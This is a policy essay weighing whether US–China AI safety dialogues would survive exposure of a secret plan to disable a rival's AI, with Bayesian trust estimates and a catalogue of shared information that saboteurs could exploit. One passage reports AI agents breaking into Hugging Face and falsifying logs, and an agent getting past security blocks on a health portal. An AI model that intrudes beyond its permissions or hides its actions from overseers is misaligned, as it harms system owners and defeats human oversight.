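The closest precedent so far for the exposure of an intervention plan involves a public report. In it, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed extreme ways of stopping China from reaching AGI first, including military strikes on its data centres. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* treats the report as close to official policy. It notes that one of the think tank's founders later became a White House official and that the lead author, Jacob Stokes, had worked in the White House. It claims only that the government might one day adopt the idea. It also plays down the difference between discussing an option and advocating it, although it acknowledges that Stokes warned of escalation. If the careers of a think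 tank's staff were enough to link a public report to the state, a secret plan at a company whose researchers attended safety dialogues would probably draw at least as much suspicion.

Some Americans have similar suspicions of China. NIPP (2026), a Washington-area defence think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. If the exposed plan were Chinese, people who hold this view would say they had been right.

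### How far the news could shift a rival's belief

The strength of the case depends on how much a piece of news should change a reasonable rival's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese institute thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a dialogue it attends is cover, meaning that the planners use the meetings to serve or hide their plan. This 5 per cent is its prior, the probability it assigns before the news. It then hears that an American participant knew of a unilateral AI plan and kept quiet.

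The institute estimates a 60 per cent chance of such news if the dialogue were cover, because a participant would very probably know of the plan and that fact might well come out. The estimate falls to 5 per cent if the dialogue were honest, since a participant might still know of a plan through other work, such as a retired official who advises a company.

If there were 2,000 dialogues like this one, a prior of 5 per cent would mean that 100 were cover and 1,900 were honest. News of this kind would emerge from 60 of the 100 and from 95 of the 1,900. Of the 155 dialogues with such news, 60, or about 39 per cent, would be cover. This is the posterior, the probability of cover that the institute should assign after hearing the news. It is almost eight times the prior, but the dialogue is still more likely honest than not.

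Weaker news has a much smaller effect. Suppose the institute learns only that a participant's employer held the plan. Few companies build the most advanced models, so an honest dialogue that invites their researchers could easily include someone from a company with a secret plan. If the chance of such news is 10 per cent when the dialogue is a cover and 5 per cent when it is honest, the news emerges from 10 of the 100 cover dialogues and 95 of the 1,900 honest ones. The probability that a dialogue with such news is a cover is then about 10 per cent.

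The table applies the same prior to all four degrees of involvement.

| What the news shows | Chance of the news if the dialogue is cover | Chance if it is honest | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link between the plan and the dialogue | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A participant's employer held the plan | 10% | 5% | about 10% |
| A participant knew of the plan | 60% | 5% | about 39% |
| Someone used the dialogue for the plan | 60% | 0.1% | about 97% |

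In the last row, the 0.1 per cent allows for forged or mistaken evidence. The posterior depends on the ratio between the two chances, not their size, so 6 per cent against 0.5 per cent would also give 39 per cent. Nobody knows how often secrets of this kind come out, but the institute only has to judge how many times more likely the news would be if the dialogue were cover than if it were not.

### When a rival would leave

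An institute that believes there is a 39 per cent chance of deception might still attend if it had enough to gain. Let *p* be the probability that the dialogue is cover. Let *B* be what the institute gains from an honest dialogue, such as better safety methods or an early warning of an accident. Let *L* be what it loses from a false one, such as details that help an attacker, or time lost to a slowdown that the other side never meant to observe. If leaving brings neither gain nor loss, the expected value of staying is

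(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

which is positive as long as *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If a false dialogue would cost four times as much as an honest one would bring, *L* = 4*B* and the limit is one fifth, or 20 per cent. The institute would stay after learning that a participant's employer held the plan, with *p* at about 10 per cent. It would leave after learning that a participant knew, with *p* at about 39 per cent. Starting from 5 per cent, any news more than 4.75 times as likely under cover as under an honest dialogue would take it past the limit.

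An institute that is already suspicious is more likely to leave. If its suspicion began at 15 per cent, the weaker news alone would raise it to about 26 per cent, and the institute would leave because of a plan that no participant had known about. If Chinese institutions believe even part of what their newspapers print about American motives, a modest revelation could be enough to make them leave.

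### Had the rivals already expected the worst?

This view assumes that the news would surprise people. Some may already assume that every great power and every leading developer has plans to disable its rivals. They would expect evidence of a plan to be nearly as likely if the dialogue were honest as if it were false. Suppose they put the chance of such evidence at 60 per cent for a false dialogue and 40 per cent for an honest one. If they had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the dialogue was false, the evidence would raise it only to about 7 per cent. Officials who openly value talks for the insight they give into the other side may be in this position. But someone who expects such plans in general could still be shocked to learn that a colleague of several years had read one and said nothing.

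Events in the autumn of 2026 also suggest that public suspicion does not reliably predict whether governments will talk. The first round of the new official US–China dialogue on AI opened a week after the Global Times editorial. The Straits Times reports that in November the two governments pledged more cooperation on AI only days after Washington had tightened its technology controls again. China Daily had recommended the planned safety dialogue in the same article that attacked the companies' appeal. State newspapers write partly to put pressure on Washington, so their accusations may overstate what Chinese officials believe. Those officials may also think the talks are worth having even with a partner they distrust.

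Chinese experts show a similar mix of suspicion and interest. Sun and Zhang complained about suppression but wanted both governments to make more use of Track II. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May 2026 that she would support exchanging model-testing methods and safety-incident reports if both sides did so on equal terms, but would oppose bringing China into frameworks defined by the United States alone. In the NPR report that KPBS republished, Jack Shanahan says that Chinese participants now admit they are behind in some areas and consider AI too important not to discuss.

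Amodei published his essay and Washington announced its controls, so Chinese officials could take both into account before the talks began. Their willingness to talk shows that they can tolerate open rivalry, but they might react differently if they learned that another participant had deceived them about a secret plan.

Exposure might do more harm among scientists than among diplomats, because the scientists seem to have higher hopes for dialogue and so more trust to lose. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. The former officials gave a better than even chance of meaningful progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about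 nearly every topic. But Kimmel surveyed only 13 people, drawn from his contacts and their referrals, and asked them about progress on particular topics, not about trust.

### Could the shared information do harm?

The size of *L* matters as much as the rival's beliefs. If a dialogue had dealt only with published research and broad principles, a deceiver would have learned little from it, so *L* would be lower. If *L* equalled *B*, the limit would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, and an institute that put the chance of cover at 39 per cent would stay, though it might be angry and ask for a different American delegation.

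Even if no technical secrets were shared, a deceiver could gain by persuading a rival to slow down, using only published arguments. How much the rival lost would depend on whether its developers had changed their plans because of the dialogue. The IDAIS statements are not binding, so a Chinese company that had not signed them or delayed any work would have lost little, even if an American participant had argued for restraint in bad faith.

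## The view that the dialogues would survive exposure

The argument that the dialogues would collapse assumes that they depend on trust, which some of the people who run them deny. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, he says that it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He also says that the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other on AI or on a long list of other issues. If he is right, exposure of a plan for unilateral AI intervention would destroy trust that the dialogue had never relied on.

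The interest he means is largely a shared fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and that AI will help draw the two countries into a war neither wants. If an American company were found to have planned to disable Chinese data centres, Chinese hospitals would still be vulnerable to criminals with good hacking tools. China would still have that reason to talk, and the United States would still be the other leading developer of AI.

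The Chinese hosts make a similar argument. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast introduction from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue, describes relations marked by "insufficient mutual trust" and suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. An organiser who only wanted to advertise the dialogue would be more likely to claim that it had built trust. The dialogue also outlasted the break in military contacts.

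Unofficial talks might also last because, according to Edelman, governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of them and can take up an idea or drop it. A government angry about an exposed plan could therefore protest through its diplomats and let its scholars keep meeting. But deniability also makes a dialogue easy to abandon, and it would make it harder for American scholars to show that their own government had not been using them.

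Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and interviewed Edelman for the podcast, has learned to expect "jagged" progress, in which some rounds seem to achieve nothing and then the talks suddenly become more productive. Participants used to this might sit through a bad year after an exposure. Hass also calls the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks "shambolic". He blames poor preparation, saying the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Two years later, the governments agreed to try again.

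### What each side expects the other to learn

Some Americans openly defend talks with China as a way to gather information. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this case to an Asia Society audience in San Francisco in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She said talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, and into its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

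Chu no longer works for the government and was arguing for official talks to an American audience, so her words are not evidence of what negotiators do. But the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, printed them, so Chinese officials could read that a former American diplomat valued talks partly as a way to find weaknesses to exploit. The official dialogue opened in New York ten weeks later.

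Americans have similar grounds for caution. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), whose scholars often write about AI talks with the United States, has links to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. An American who explains a testing method to a CICIR scholar has to assume that the explanation may reach the ministry.

If both sides expect participants to report to their governments, proof that one did so should change very little. Suppose a Chinese institute thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a dialogue is cover, and then learns that an American participant wrote up the meetings for officials in Washington. It might consider such a report 95 per cent likely if the dialogue were cover and 90 per cent likely if it were honest, because American participants in honest dialogues report home too. Its estimate of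 the chance that the dialogue is cover would then rise only to about 5.3 per cent.

### The strains of 2026

Disputes over distillation and chip controls strained the channels in 2026, but experts kept meeting. At the end of April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion of AI's dangers on Capitol Hill with the Chinese researchers Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who is an IDAIS signatory, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

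AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, then committed a series of break-ins. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* cites a Reuters report that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

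Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health data portal in June. China Central Television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reports that security controls blocked the agent while it was collecting medical data, and that it then found a way in, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians on 10 September.

Two weeks after that email, Trump and Xi agreed on the channel for AI incidents. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun, who had recently warned against American fearmongering about AI, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

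State television described the break-ins as AI going out of bounds, though it could have presented them as proof of American aggression. It set them beside a remark by Geoffrey Hinton that no country wants AI to take over. The same programme showed Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, saying he understood that the channel was already running. No official statement had confirmed this by mid-November.

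Spying allegations surrounding the American chipmaker Nvidia did not stop the next summit either. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that the allegations did not come up when the presidents met in November. In the same interview, he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks and said the agreement on human control had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, so at least in public he kept the two subjects apart.

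These events show that official talks can continue amid accusations of copying, spying and reckless testing. They are much weaker evidence that talks would survive the exposure of a secret plan. The break-ins were accidents, and their known victims were an American company and the Australian government. Anyone who builds AI agents can imagine having the same accident, so the news gave China and the United States a common danger. It may even have helped bring about the agreement, in which case the dialogue benefited from the strain. A plan to disable Chinese AI would instead make one party a threat to the other.

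Melanie Sisson of Brookings, discussing the incident channel with VOA, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government whose company has lost control of an agent has good reason to warn a country the agent might reach, because the warning could prevent retaliation. A government planning an attack would be very unlikely to report it. After an exposure, China would also have to wonder whether an agent that the United States reported as escaped had been released on purpose. That doubt would make American warnings less believable, but it would also increase both governments' need for a direct contact.

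China Central Television compares the channel with the hotline between Moscow and Washington, whose history is closer to the exposure of a plan. The Cuban missile crisis began in 1962 when American spy planes found missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly placed in Cuba. The missiles were a serious threat to the United States, and within a year of their discovery the two governments had opened a new official channel. They signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line working by August.

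The parallel with the Cold War hotline supports only part of the case. Each government could destroy much of the other's country, so both could see the value of a fast message without trusting each other. The hotline carried messages between leaders and did not require Soviet scientists to explain their safety methods to American ones. If a unilateral AI plan were exposed, governments might well keep their official emergency channels, or add more because of the exposure, while scientists stopped talking freely.

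### A framework meant to outlast competition

Liu Chong, who heads a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, has proposed an arrangement that would require relatively little trust. He wants to manage AI's dangers separately from the contest over technology, under a minimum framework that both countries would keep even if the contest grew fiercer. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report by the South Korean news agency Newspim, described the proposal on 30 September, just after the Washington summit.

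The framework would begin with a common vocabulary. Governments, companies and researchers would agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when rising danger should lead a developer to slow or stop training. Neither country would have to adopt the other's industrial policy or hand over core technology or model parameters. Liu doubts that anyone can draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe AI while the technology changes so fast, so he prefers responses that adjust to the level of danger rather than abstract red lines. His view differs from the IDAIS Beijing statement, which sets out red lines.

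His colleague Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, also takes rivalry as given. Li writes in HK01's *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that talks will not change the competitive basis of American strategy, but that the two leading countries will meet new dangers first and that nobody yet knows how they will develop. Li would start with notification of major incidents and joint exercises on extreme scenarios.

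An exposed plan would leave much of this intact. A shared definition of a security incident is useful to a government whether or not it trusts the other side. Liu also wants closer supervision of frontier developers and says American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because so many of their best models are closed. If an American company had secretly planned to disable its rivals, he could say that he had been right to ask for both. China might then stay in the talks and press harder for inspection of American companies.

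But even Liu's minimum requires some trust. He hopes that trust will grow gradually from the shared vocabulary, and he calls for the two countries to secure a space for it. His threshold for stopping training would need more trust than the rest because, as with the Beijing red lines, a planner would gain if its rivals stopped and it did not. Li's own limits on fair competition would also exclude a sabotage plan, because Li says countries should compete through their own innovation, limit military uses and keep crisis channels open.

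### Expecting a colleague to learn, and finding that she planned an attack

The argument from expected information gathering is sound, but only for the uses of information that participants expect. A Chinese scientist who assumes that an American colleague will report their dinner conversation can choose her words with a likely reader in mind, perhaps an official who wants to know how far Chinese laboratories have come. She may have explained how her laboratory recovers from a server failure because this would not help an official compare the two countries' progress. If the actual reader was a team deciding which laboratory to disable, she may have told them something they could use.

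Chu's remark doesn't distinguish between two ways to "exploit" a vulnerability: knowing which chips to put under export control, which was once her job, and knowing which computers to attack. Chinese officials probably expect the first from any American negotiator. They may expect the second from the American military, but not necessarily from the computer scientist across the table.

The effect of exposure therefore depends on what the evidence shows. A report to Washington barely moved the Chinese institute's estimate from its starting 5 per cent. The estimate would rise to about 97 per cent, on the figures used earlier for a dialogue that someone had used for a plan, if investigators found that planners had requested and received the same report to choose targets. A general expectation of spying would not protect the dialogue from that discovery.

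Mutual interest may not preserve a particular dialogue, because institutes can discuss the same subject with other partners. A Chinese institute worried about AI and biological weapons could leave a compromised dialogue and discuss them with Europeans or Singaporeans, or through the United Nations, to which Guo would give the central role in AI governance. Edelman would reply that American and Chinese experts can't be replaced, since their countries have the most to gain and lose. That is a good reason for the two countries to keep talking, but another pair of institutions could host the talks.

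### When a rival would stay

Whether a rival stays depends heavily on how much it could lose from a false dialogue. On the earlier calculation, an institute stays while *p*, the probability that the dialogue is cover, is below *B*/(*B* + *L*), which was 20 per cent when the loss *L* was four times the gain *B*. If the participants have discussed only published work and definitions, and the institute would lose half as much from a false dialogue as it would gain from an honest one, then *L* = 0.5*B* and the limit rises to 1/1.5, or about 67 per cent.

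An institute that began at 5 per cent would now leave only after news more than 38 times as likely if the dialogue is a cover as if it is honest. The previous threshold was 4.75 times. The table applies the new limit to that institute and to a more suspicious one that began at 15 per cent, using the same illustrative chances as before.

| What the news shows | Starting at 5% | Starting at 15% |
|---|---|---|
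| No link between the plan and the dialogue | 5%, stays | 15%, stays |
| A participant's employer held the plan | about 10%, stays | about 26%, stays |
| A participant knew of the plan | about 39%, stays | about 68%, just over the limit |
| Someone used the dialogue for the plan | about 97%, leaves | about 99%, leaves |

The view that the dialogues would survive holds for most kinds of exposure when little is at stake in the conversation. It fails when someone has used the dialogue to further the plan. A suspicious institute would also be close to leaving once it learned that a participant knew about the plan.

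Chu's remarks point to a benefit that this calculation leaves out. It assumes that an institute which leaves gains and loses nothing, whereas she thinks that leaving means being shut out. Let *V* be what the institute learns about the other side by attending, even if the dialogue is cover, and let *B* count only the other gains from an honest dialogue. It should then stay as long as

*p* < (*B* + *V*)/(*B* + *L*)

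If *L* = 4*B* and *V* = *B*, the limit doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, so an institute that sees a 39 per cent chance that the dialogue is cover would narrowly choose to stay. If *V* is greater than *L*, it should stay even when it is certain that the dialogue is cover, because it learns more than it gives away. Intelligence services might find this attractive, but a scientist who came to make AI safer might not. A deceiver who controls what visitors see can also make *V* very small, or feed them false information that leaves them worse informed than before.

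## Which shared information could be reread as reconnaissance

An institute that learns of a secret plan will want to know what its people gave away in the meetings. The loss from a false dialogue, *L* in the earlier calculations, depends on what they said. Information counts as reconnaissance when someone gathers it to act against the party it concerns, even if the person who asked for it meant no harm. A scientist can ask an honest question, put the answer in a trip report and never learn who read it.

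Organisers publish statements and agendas rather than transcripts. These and participants' proposals show what kinds of information come up. Whether each kind could be reread as reconnaissance depends on what honest purpose it serves, what someone planning an intervention would gain from it and whether an outsider could find it anyway.

### What the advice on topics guards against

The most complete guidance on what to discuss is *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Guest and Williams look for topics that would make a US–China meeting worthwhile without leaking sensitive information, and they test each topic against two dangers. One is proliferation, by which they mean spreading knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. The other is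 unintended capabilities disclosure, where a rival learns, against a government's wishes, how capable that country's AI is.

Sharing safety research can spread AI capabilities because some of it also makes AI more useful. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models easier to steer. An American who explained this method to a Chinese laboratory might reduce the risk of an accident there but also help it build a better product or weapon.

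A participant may reveal something on purpose to build trust, or may be unable to discuss a subject without giving something away. Guest and Williams describe three ways such disclosures could hurt a country. A rival that knows where the country is strong can compete elsewhere. If it learns that the AI running some critical infrastructure is fragile, it can attack that. And if it becomes more certain of what it faces, it may act more boldly.

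Their general advice is to avoid discussing non-public technical details or capabilities. Most of the usual subjects can be discussed within this limit, including red lines, national regulation, international institutions and good practice at developers. They accept that these discussions can still reveal information. If participants keep returning to AI-enabled cyberattacks as the most likely route to catastrophe, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that those participants have seen a model that is good at cyberattacks.

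This is sound advice for a government that worries about losing a technological race. Someone planning to disable a rival's AI needs to know where the project is weak, when it will become a threat and how quickly its owners would react, but not how to build the model. Guest and Williams touch on these needs when they mention fragile infrastructure, but they consider only the topics on the agenda. They leave out spying on the people who attend, which they say they would like others to study. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) comes closer to addressing the planner's needs. It treats exposing sensitive information as one risk of joint safety research and giving a malicious rival opportunities to do harm as another.

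The difference between what would help a competitor in a race and what would help a saboteur matters most for tests of AI models. Guest and Williams separate tests for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons, from tests for evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto a server its developer doesn't control. They consider evasive tests safer to discuss, because a rival could hardly use an AI that escapes human control as a weapon against the other country. But a planner who hoped to secretly corrupt a rival's model would be very interested in how the rival's tests look for hidden behaviour.

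### Limits, weaknesses and checks

Red lines are the easiest information to justify sharing, because a limit on AI works only if the other side knows about it. The same is true of capability thresholds, the levels of performance at which a developer must test more or stop. The IDAIS statements are public, and Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the Venice recommendations in full. Those recommendations propose early-warning thresholds to show when a model may be close to crossing a red line.

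A planner would learn little from such a text, but might learn something from the argument over where to set the threshold. If a scientist pushes hard for a higher number, the planner may infer that her laboratory is about to pass the lower one. Guest and Williams similarly argue that when a developer starts testing for a particular dangerous ability, people who hear of it may infer that its models could have that ability. Anyone who meant to act before a rival got too far ahead would want this information.

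Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that the two governments identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyber incidents. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, names energy, finance and healthcare, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Naming these sectors would reveal little, since their importance is already obvious. But if the governments listed particular facilities, each would reveal to its rival which losses it feared most.

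Known weaknesses in safeguards are more sensitive. Helping one laboratory warn another about a flaw before it causes an accident is among the most useful things a safety dialogue can do. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official talks to cover testing protocols, red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and techniques that keep models inside safe environments. But someone planning an intervention could use an unfixed flaw to break into a system. Researchers publish many such flaws, so their existence is rarely secret, but laboratories usually keep secret which ones they have yet to fix. A participant could reveal this in a casual remark.

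Participants sometimes admit weaknesses in public because it helps their argument. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing. The American side recognised that Chinese controls on rare earths affected the US semiconductor and defence industries. The Chinese side acknowledged that retaliating with those controls could cost China market share. Both admissions supported the case for restraint.

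The same agreement lists heat, energy supply and cooling as growing limits on advanced computing. Hendrycks and colleagues include cyberattacks on cooling and power in their ladder of sabotage, so someone rereading the agreement after an exposure might think the Americans had been looking for targets. That would be unfair, since these limits are common knowledge in the data-centre business. The agreement also recommends that neither country attack the other's AI data centres, but a suspicious reader might overlook this. Many other ordinary remarks could be misread in the same way.

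Honest and hostile uses overlap most for information about developers' security practices. Developers who compare how they guard model weights can make theft by criminals or terrorists less likely. The same details would help someone get past those protections, so Guest and Williams count them among the riskier subjects. They would rather discuss measures that still work when everyone understands them, such as norms about which research to publish. Companies announce broad security commitments, but outsiders can't easily see whether a company has, for example, divided sensitive knowledge among separate teams. Even confirmation that it had not would help someone planning an intervention.

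Methods for verifying limits on training or chips are meant to keep governments from having to rely on one another's word. The Venice recommendations mention independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, which might eventually let one state check another's declarations of large training runs. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggests that the two countries could notify each other of major training runs, modeled on a 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents that included warnings of planned missile launches.

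A planner could learn from a declaration of this kind when a rival's project had reached an important stage. Knowledge of what the checks miss would help a developer that wanted others to respect limits while it hid its own training. General descriptions of the methods are public, and the Venice text calls for international teams to stress-test them. But such tests find failures, and a list of unrepaired failures would be very useful to a cheat. The training declarations would probably stay confidential between the governments.

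### Procedures and people

A warning about a runaway AI is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it, and existing channels may not ensure that. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the US-China military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the air collision in 2001. They propose a civilian channel limited to technical facts. In one option, the State Department would lead for the US with help from the US safety institute (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration.

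Elmgren and Koh say the channel should not be a venue for "attribution, intelligence exchange, or broader AI-governance disputes", but it would still produce information that an intelligence service would want. They want the two sides to maintain it through regular non-emergency exchanges, which would show each side how long the other took to reply. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, add a consultation after each incident to review what happened. An honest review would have to cover what went wrong in the response, so each government would learn a good deal about the other's defences. Although the proposals are public, the names, hours and habits of the people on duty would not be.

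Scott Kennedy's account of Track II shows that how each government makes decisions is also a legitimate subject. A government that knows who must approve an answer is less likely to mistake silence for hostility. The planner would look in the same information for the point at which a decision gets stuck. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities while the power to manage a national crisis is in government. That general point would not help the planner, but knowing how long a particular engineer's warning would take to reach a minister could, because few people outside the system would know it.

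The other side can also learn something from the choice of delegates. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. They quote the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who wants the talks to include people with cyber, AI, intelligence and laboratory expertise. Intelligence specialists could help judge whether an incident was an accident or an attack. But if a secret plan were later exposed, the other side would probably investigate them first. Chu's remarks about vulnerabilities would make such a delegation look worse.

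Information about who trusts whom is the least technical kind, but it may be among the most valuable in a crisis, because an assurance works only if the listener believes the speaker. Ruhl recounts that in 2020 American defence officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack.

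A planner who knew whose word a rival trusted could ask that person to lie, but it might be easier to tell them nothing about the plan. If a Chinese laboratory suspected an attack and called an American scientist it had known for years, she might honestly say that she had heard of no such thing and that the fault was probably technical. Her sincerity would make the reassurance more convincing, and the laboratory would lose time. Participants' names are often public, since the National Committee's agreement lists its delegates and IDAIS lists its signatories, but no list records how much any two participants trust each other.

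| Kind of information | Honest purpose | What a planner would gain | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines and capability thresholds | Both sides know what to avoid and when to test more | A hint of how close a rival is to a dangerous capability | Mostly |
| Known weaknesses in safeguards | Others can fix the same flaw | Knowledge of which defences would fail | Many flaws are; which laboratories still have them usually isn't |
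| Security practice at developers | Models become harder to steal | Knowledge of how well a developer protects its models | Broad commitments only |
| Methods for verifying limits on training or chips | Agreements don't have to rest on trust | Timing of a rival's large training runs; gaps in the checks | General methods are; training declarations probably wouldn't be |
| Emergency procedures and contacts | Warnings arrive quickly and reach the right people | The rival's reaction time | Proposals are; working details aren't |
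| How each government decides | Fewer misread signals | The point at which a decision would stall | Formal structures are; actual practice only partly |
| Who trusts whom | Someone will believe an urgent message | Knowledge of whose reassurance would delay a response | Names often are; relationships aren't |

### A question about reaction time

In an invented meeting, with invented times, an American participant asks a Chinese colleague how fast her government could notice and halt a runaway model. She says that the developer would need about six hours to notice, that reaching an official with the authority to act would take another three, and that stopping the model would take one more, for a total of about ten hours.

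A group planning for accidents needs to know this. Ruhl imagines a model in a third country that starts accumulating money on the world's stock markets and tries to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. China finds out, and the two governments may have only minutes to prevent a catastrophe. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have similarly warned that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected country might have minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

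Ten hours is far too long in such a case. Even if a runaway model took four hours to do serious harm, the response would come six hours late. Noticing the problem takes six of the ten hours, so the group would start there. If better monitoring cut that to one hour, the total would fall to five. A contact who was always on duty might cut the next step from three hours to one, and the government could then halt the model after three hours, an hour before it did serious harm. The American would do the same exercise with his own country's figures and might well find that his side was slower. Each government would also learn how long to wait before concluding that the other had missed a warning.

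Suppose a planner at an American company reads the same answer in a trip report. He learns that sabotage taking eight hours would be over before anyone stopped it, but sabotage taking twelve would not. The breakdown is more useful to him than the total, because he can see from it whether to worry more about someone noticing or about someone reacting. If the Chinese scientist had also explained what kind of report would persuade an official to halt a model, the planner might be able to cause a halt with a false alarm.

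As with the earlier question about tampered training data, neither the wording nor most follow-up questions would show which use the American had in mind. For example, he might ask whether the response was slower on public holidays. A saboteur would want to know that, but so would anyone planning for accidents, because a model could escape control on a holiday. His willingness to answer the question himself would be a better sign of his intent, though an imperfect one, because he could give a false figure that the Chinese scientist would have difficulty checking.

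The group's later behavior would be more informative. Someone interested in safety wants the ten-hour response time cut to three, which would make the planner's report out of date and his target harder to attack. A group that returned every year to help the other side respond faster would therefore be working against the plan. It would look more suspicious if the group collected the figure and never mentioned the subject again, although people also drop subjects because they are busy or their funding has ended.

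The question itself should do little to change what the Chinese institute believes about the dialogue, because any serious group working on loss of control would probably ask it. Reviewing the answer mostly affects the institute's estimate of *L*, what it stood to lose if the colleague was deceiving it. The institute needs evidence about the colleague to determine whether he was.

### What publication leaves out

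An organiser could reply that nearly all of this information is public. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) looks for common ground by analysing more than 40 primary policy and corporate governance documents. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries and finds worries about loss of control on each side. An intelligence service with more staff and better translators could do the same work without sending anyone to a conference.

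Outsiders can learn even reaction times from real incidents, without any dialogue. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to notice that one of its agents had broken into the Australian health data portal. Official talks need not reveal much more. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that the US and Chinese governments begin with a commitment to test AI before using it in military decisions, without sharing model weights, source code, classified data or sensitive military workflows.

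This answer is strong for red lines and the general design of verification, but weaker for anything that depends on whether an institution does what its documents say. A published procedure might require a duty officer to answer within an hour. If a participant laughs when someone mentions it, or admits that nobody has ever rehearsed it, a listener learns something that no document contains. A listener may learn as much from a long pause before an official says that his ministry could order a laboratory to stop.

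Personal contacts are also missing from the published texts. The National Committee's agreement records what both sides accepted after four days together, but not who resisted, who gave way or who called a ministry during the talks. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official for AI, have met Chinese counterparts in Shanghai and Beijing. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they describe this quiet work as testing frameworks, "building relationships" and looking for common ground. They present it as the foundation for serious dialogue, and it is hard to see how such dialogue could work without it. After an exposure, Chinese officials would notice Kelly's and Beall's former employers and might wonder what else the relationships had been for.

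Hesitation and candour are not always reliable signs, however. An official may pause because he is hiding a weakness, or because he is tired or waiting for the interpreter. Guest and Williams note that claims made in live discussion are hard to verify and that participants might allude to secret projects that sound more impressive than they are. A planner who built an operation on such impressions could make a serious mistake. The impressions would be most useful to someone who already had other evidence and wanted to know whether to believe it.

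Participants could avoid much of the danger by keeping to published research. Guest and Williams think that such discussions would add little to the risk of a leak, but that they might be more productive if people could describe problems they had seen in unreleased systems. The same remark therefore often adds to both *B*, the gain from an honest dialogue, and *L*.

An institute's decision to stay depends on the ratio of the gain, *B*, to the loss, *L*. Without the extra benefit that Chu describes, the limit is *B*/(*B* + *L*), so halving both doesn't change it, but leaving out particular subjects can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that *B* is 1 and *L* is 4, which puts the limit at 20 per cent. Of that gain and loss, talk of red lines supplies 0.4 and 0.2, and talk of security practice supplies 0.2 and 2.8.

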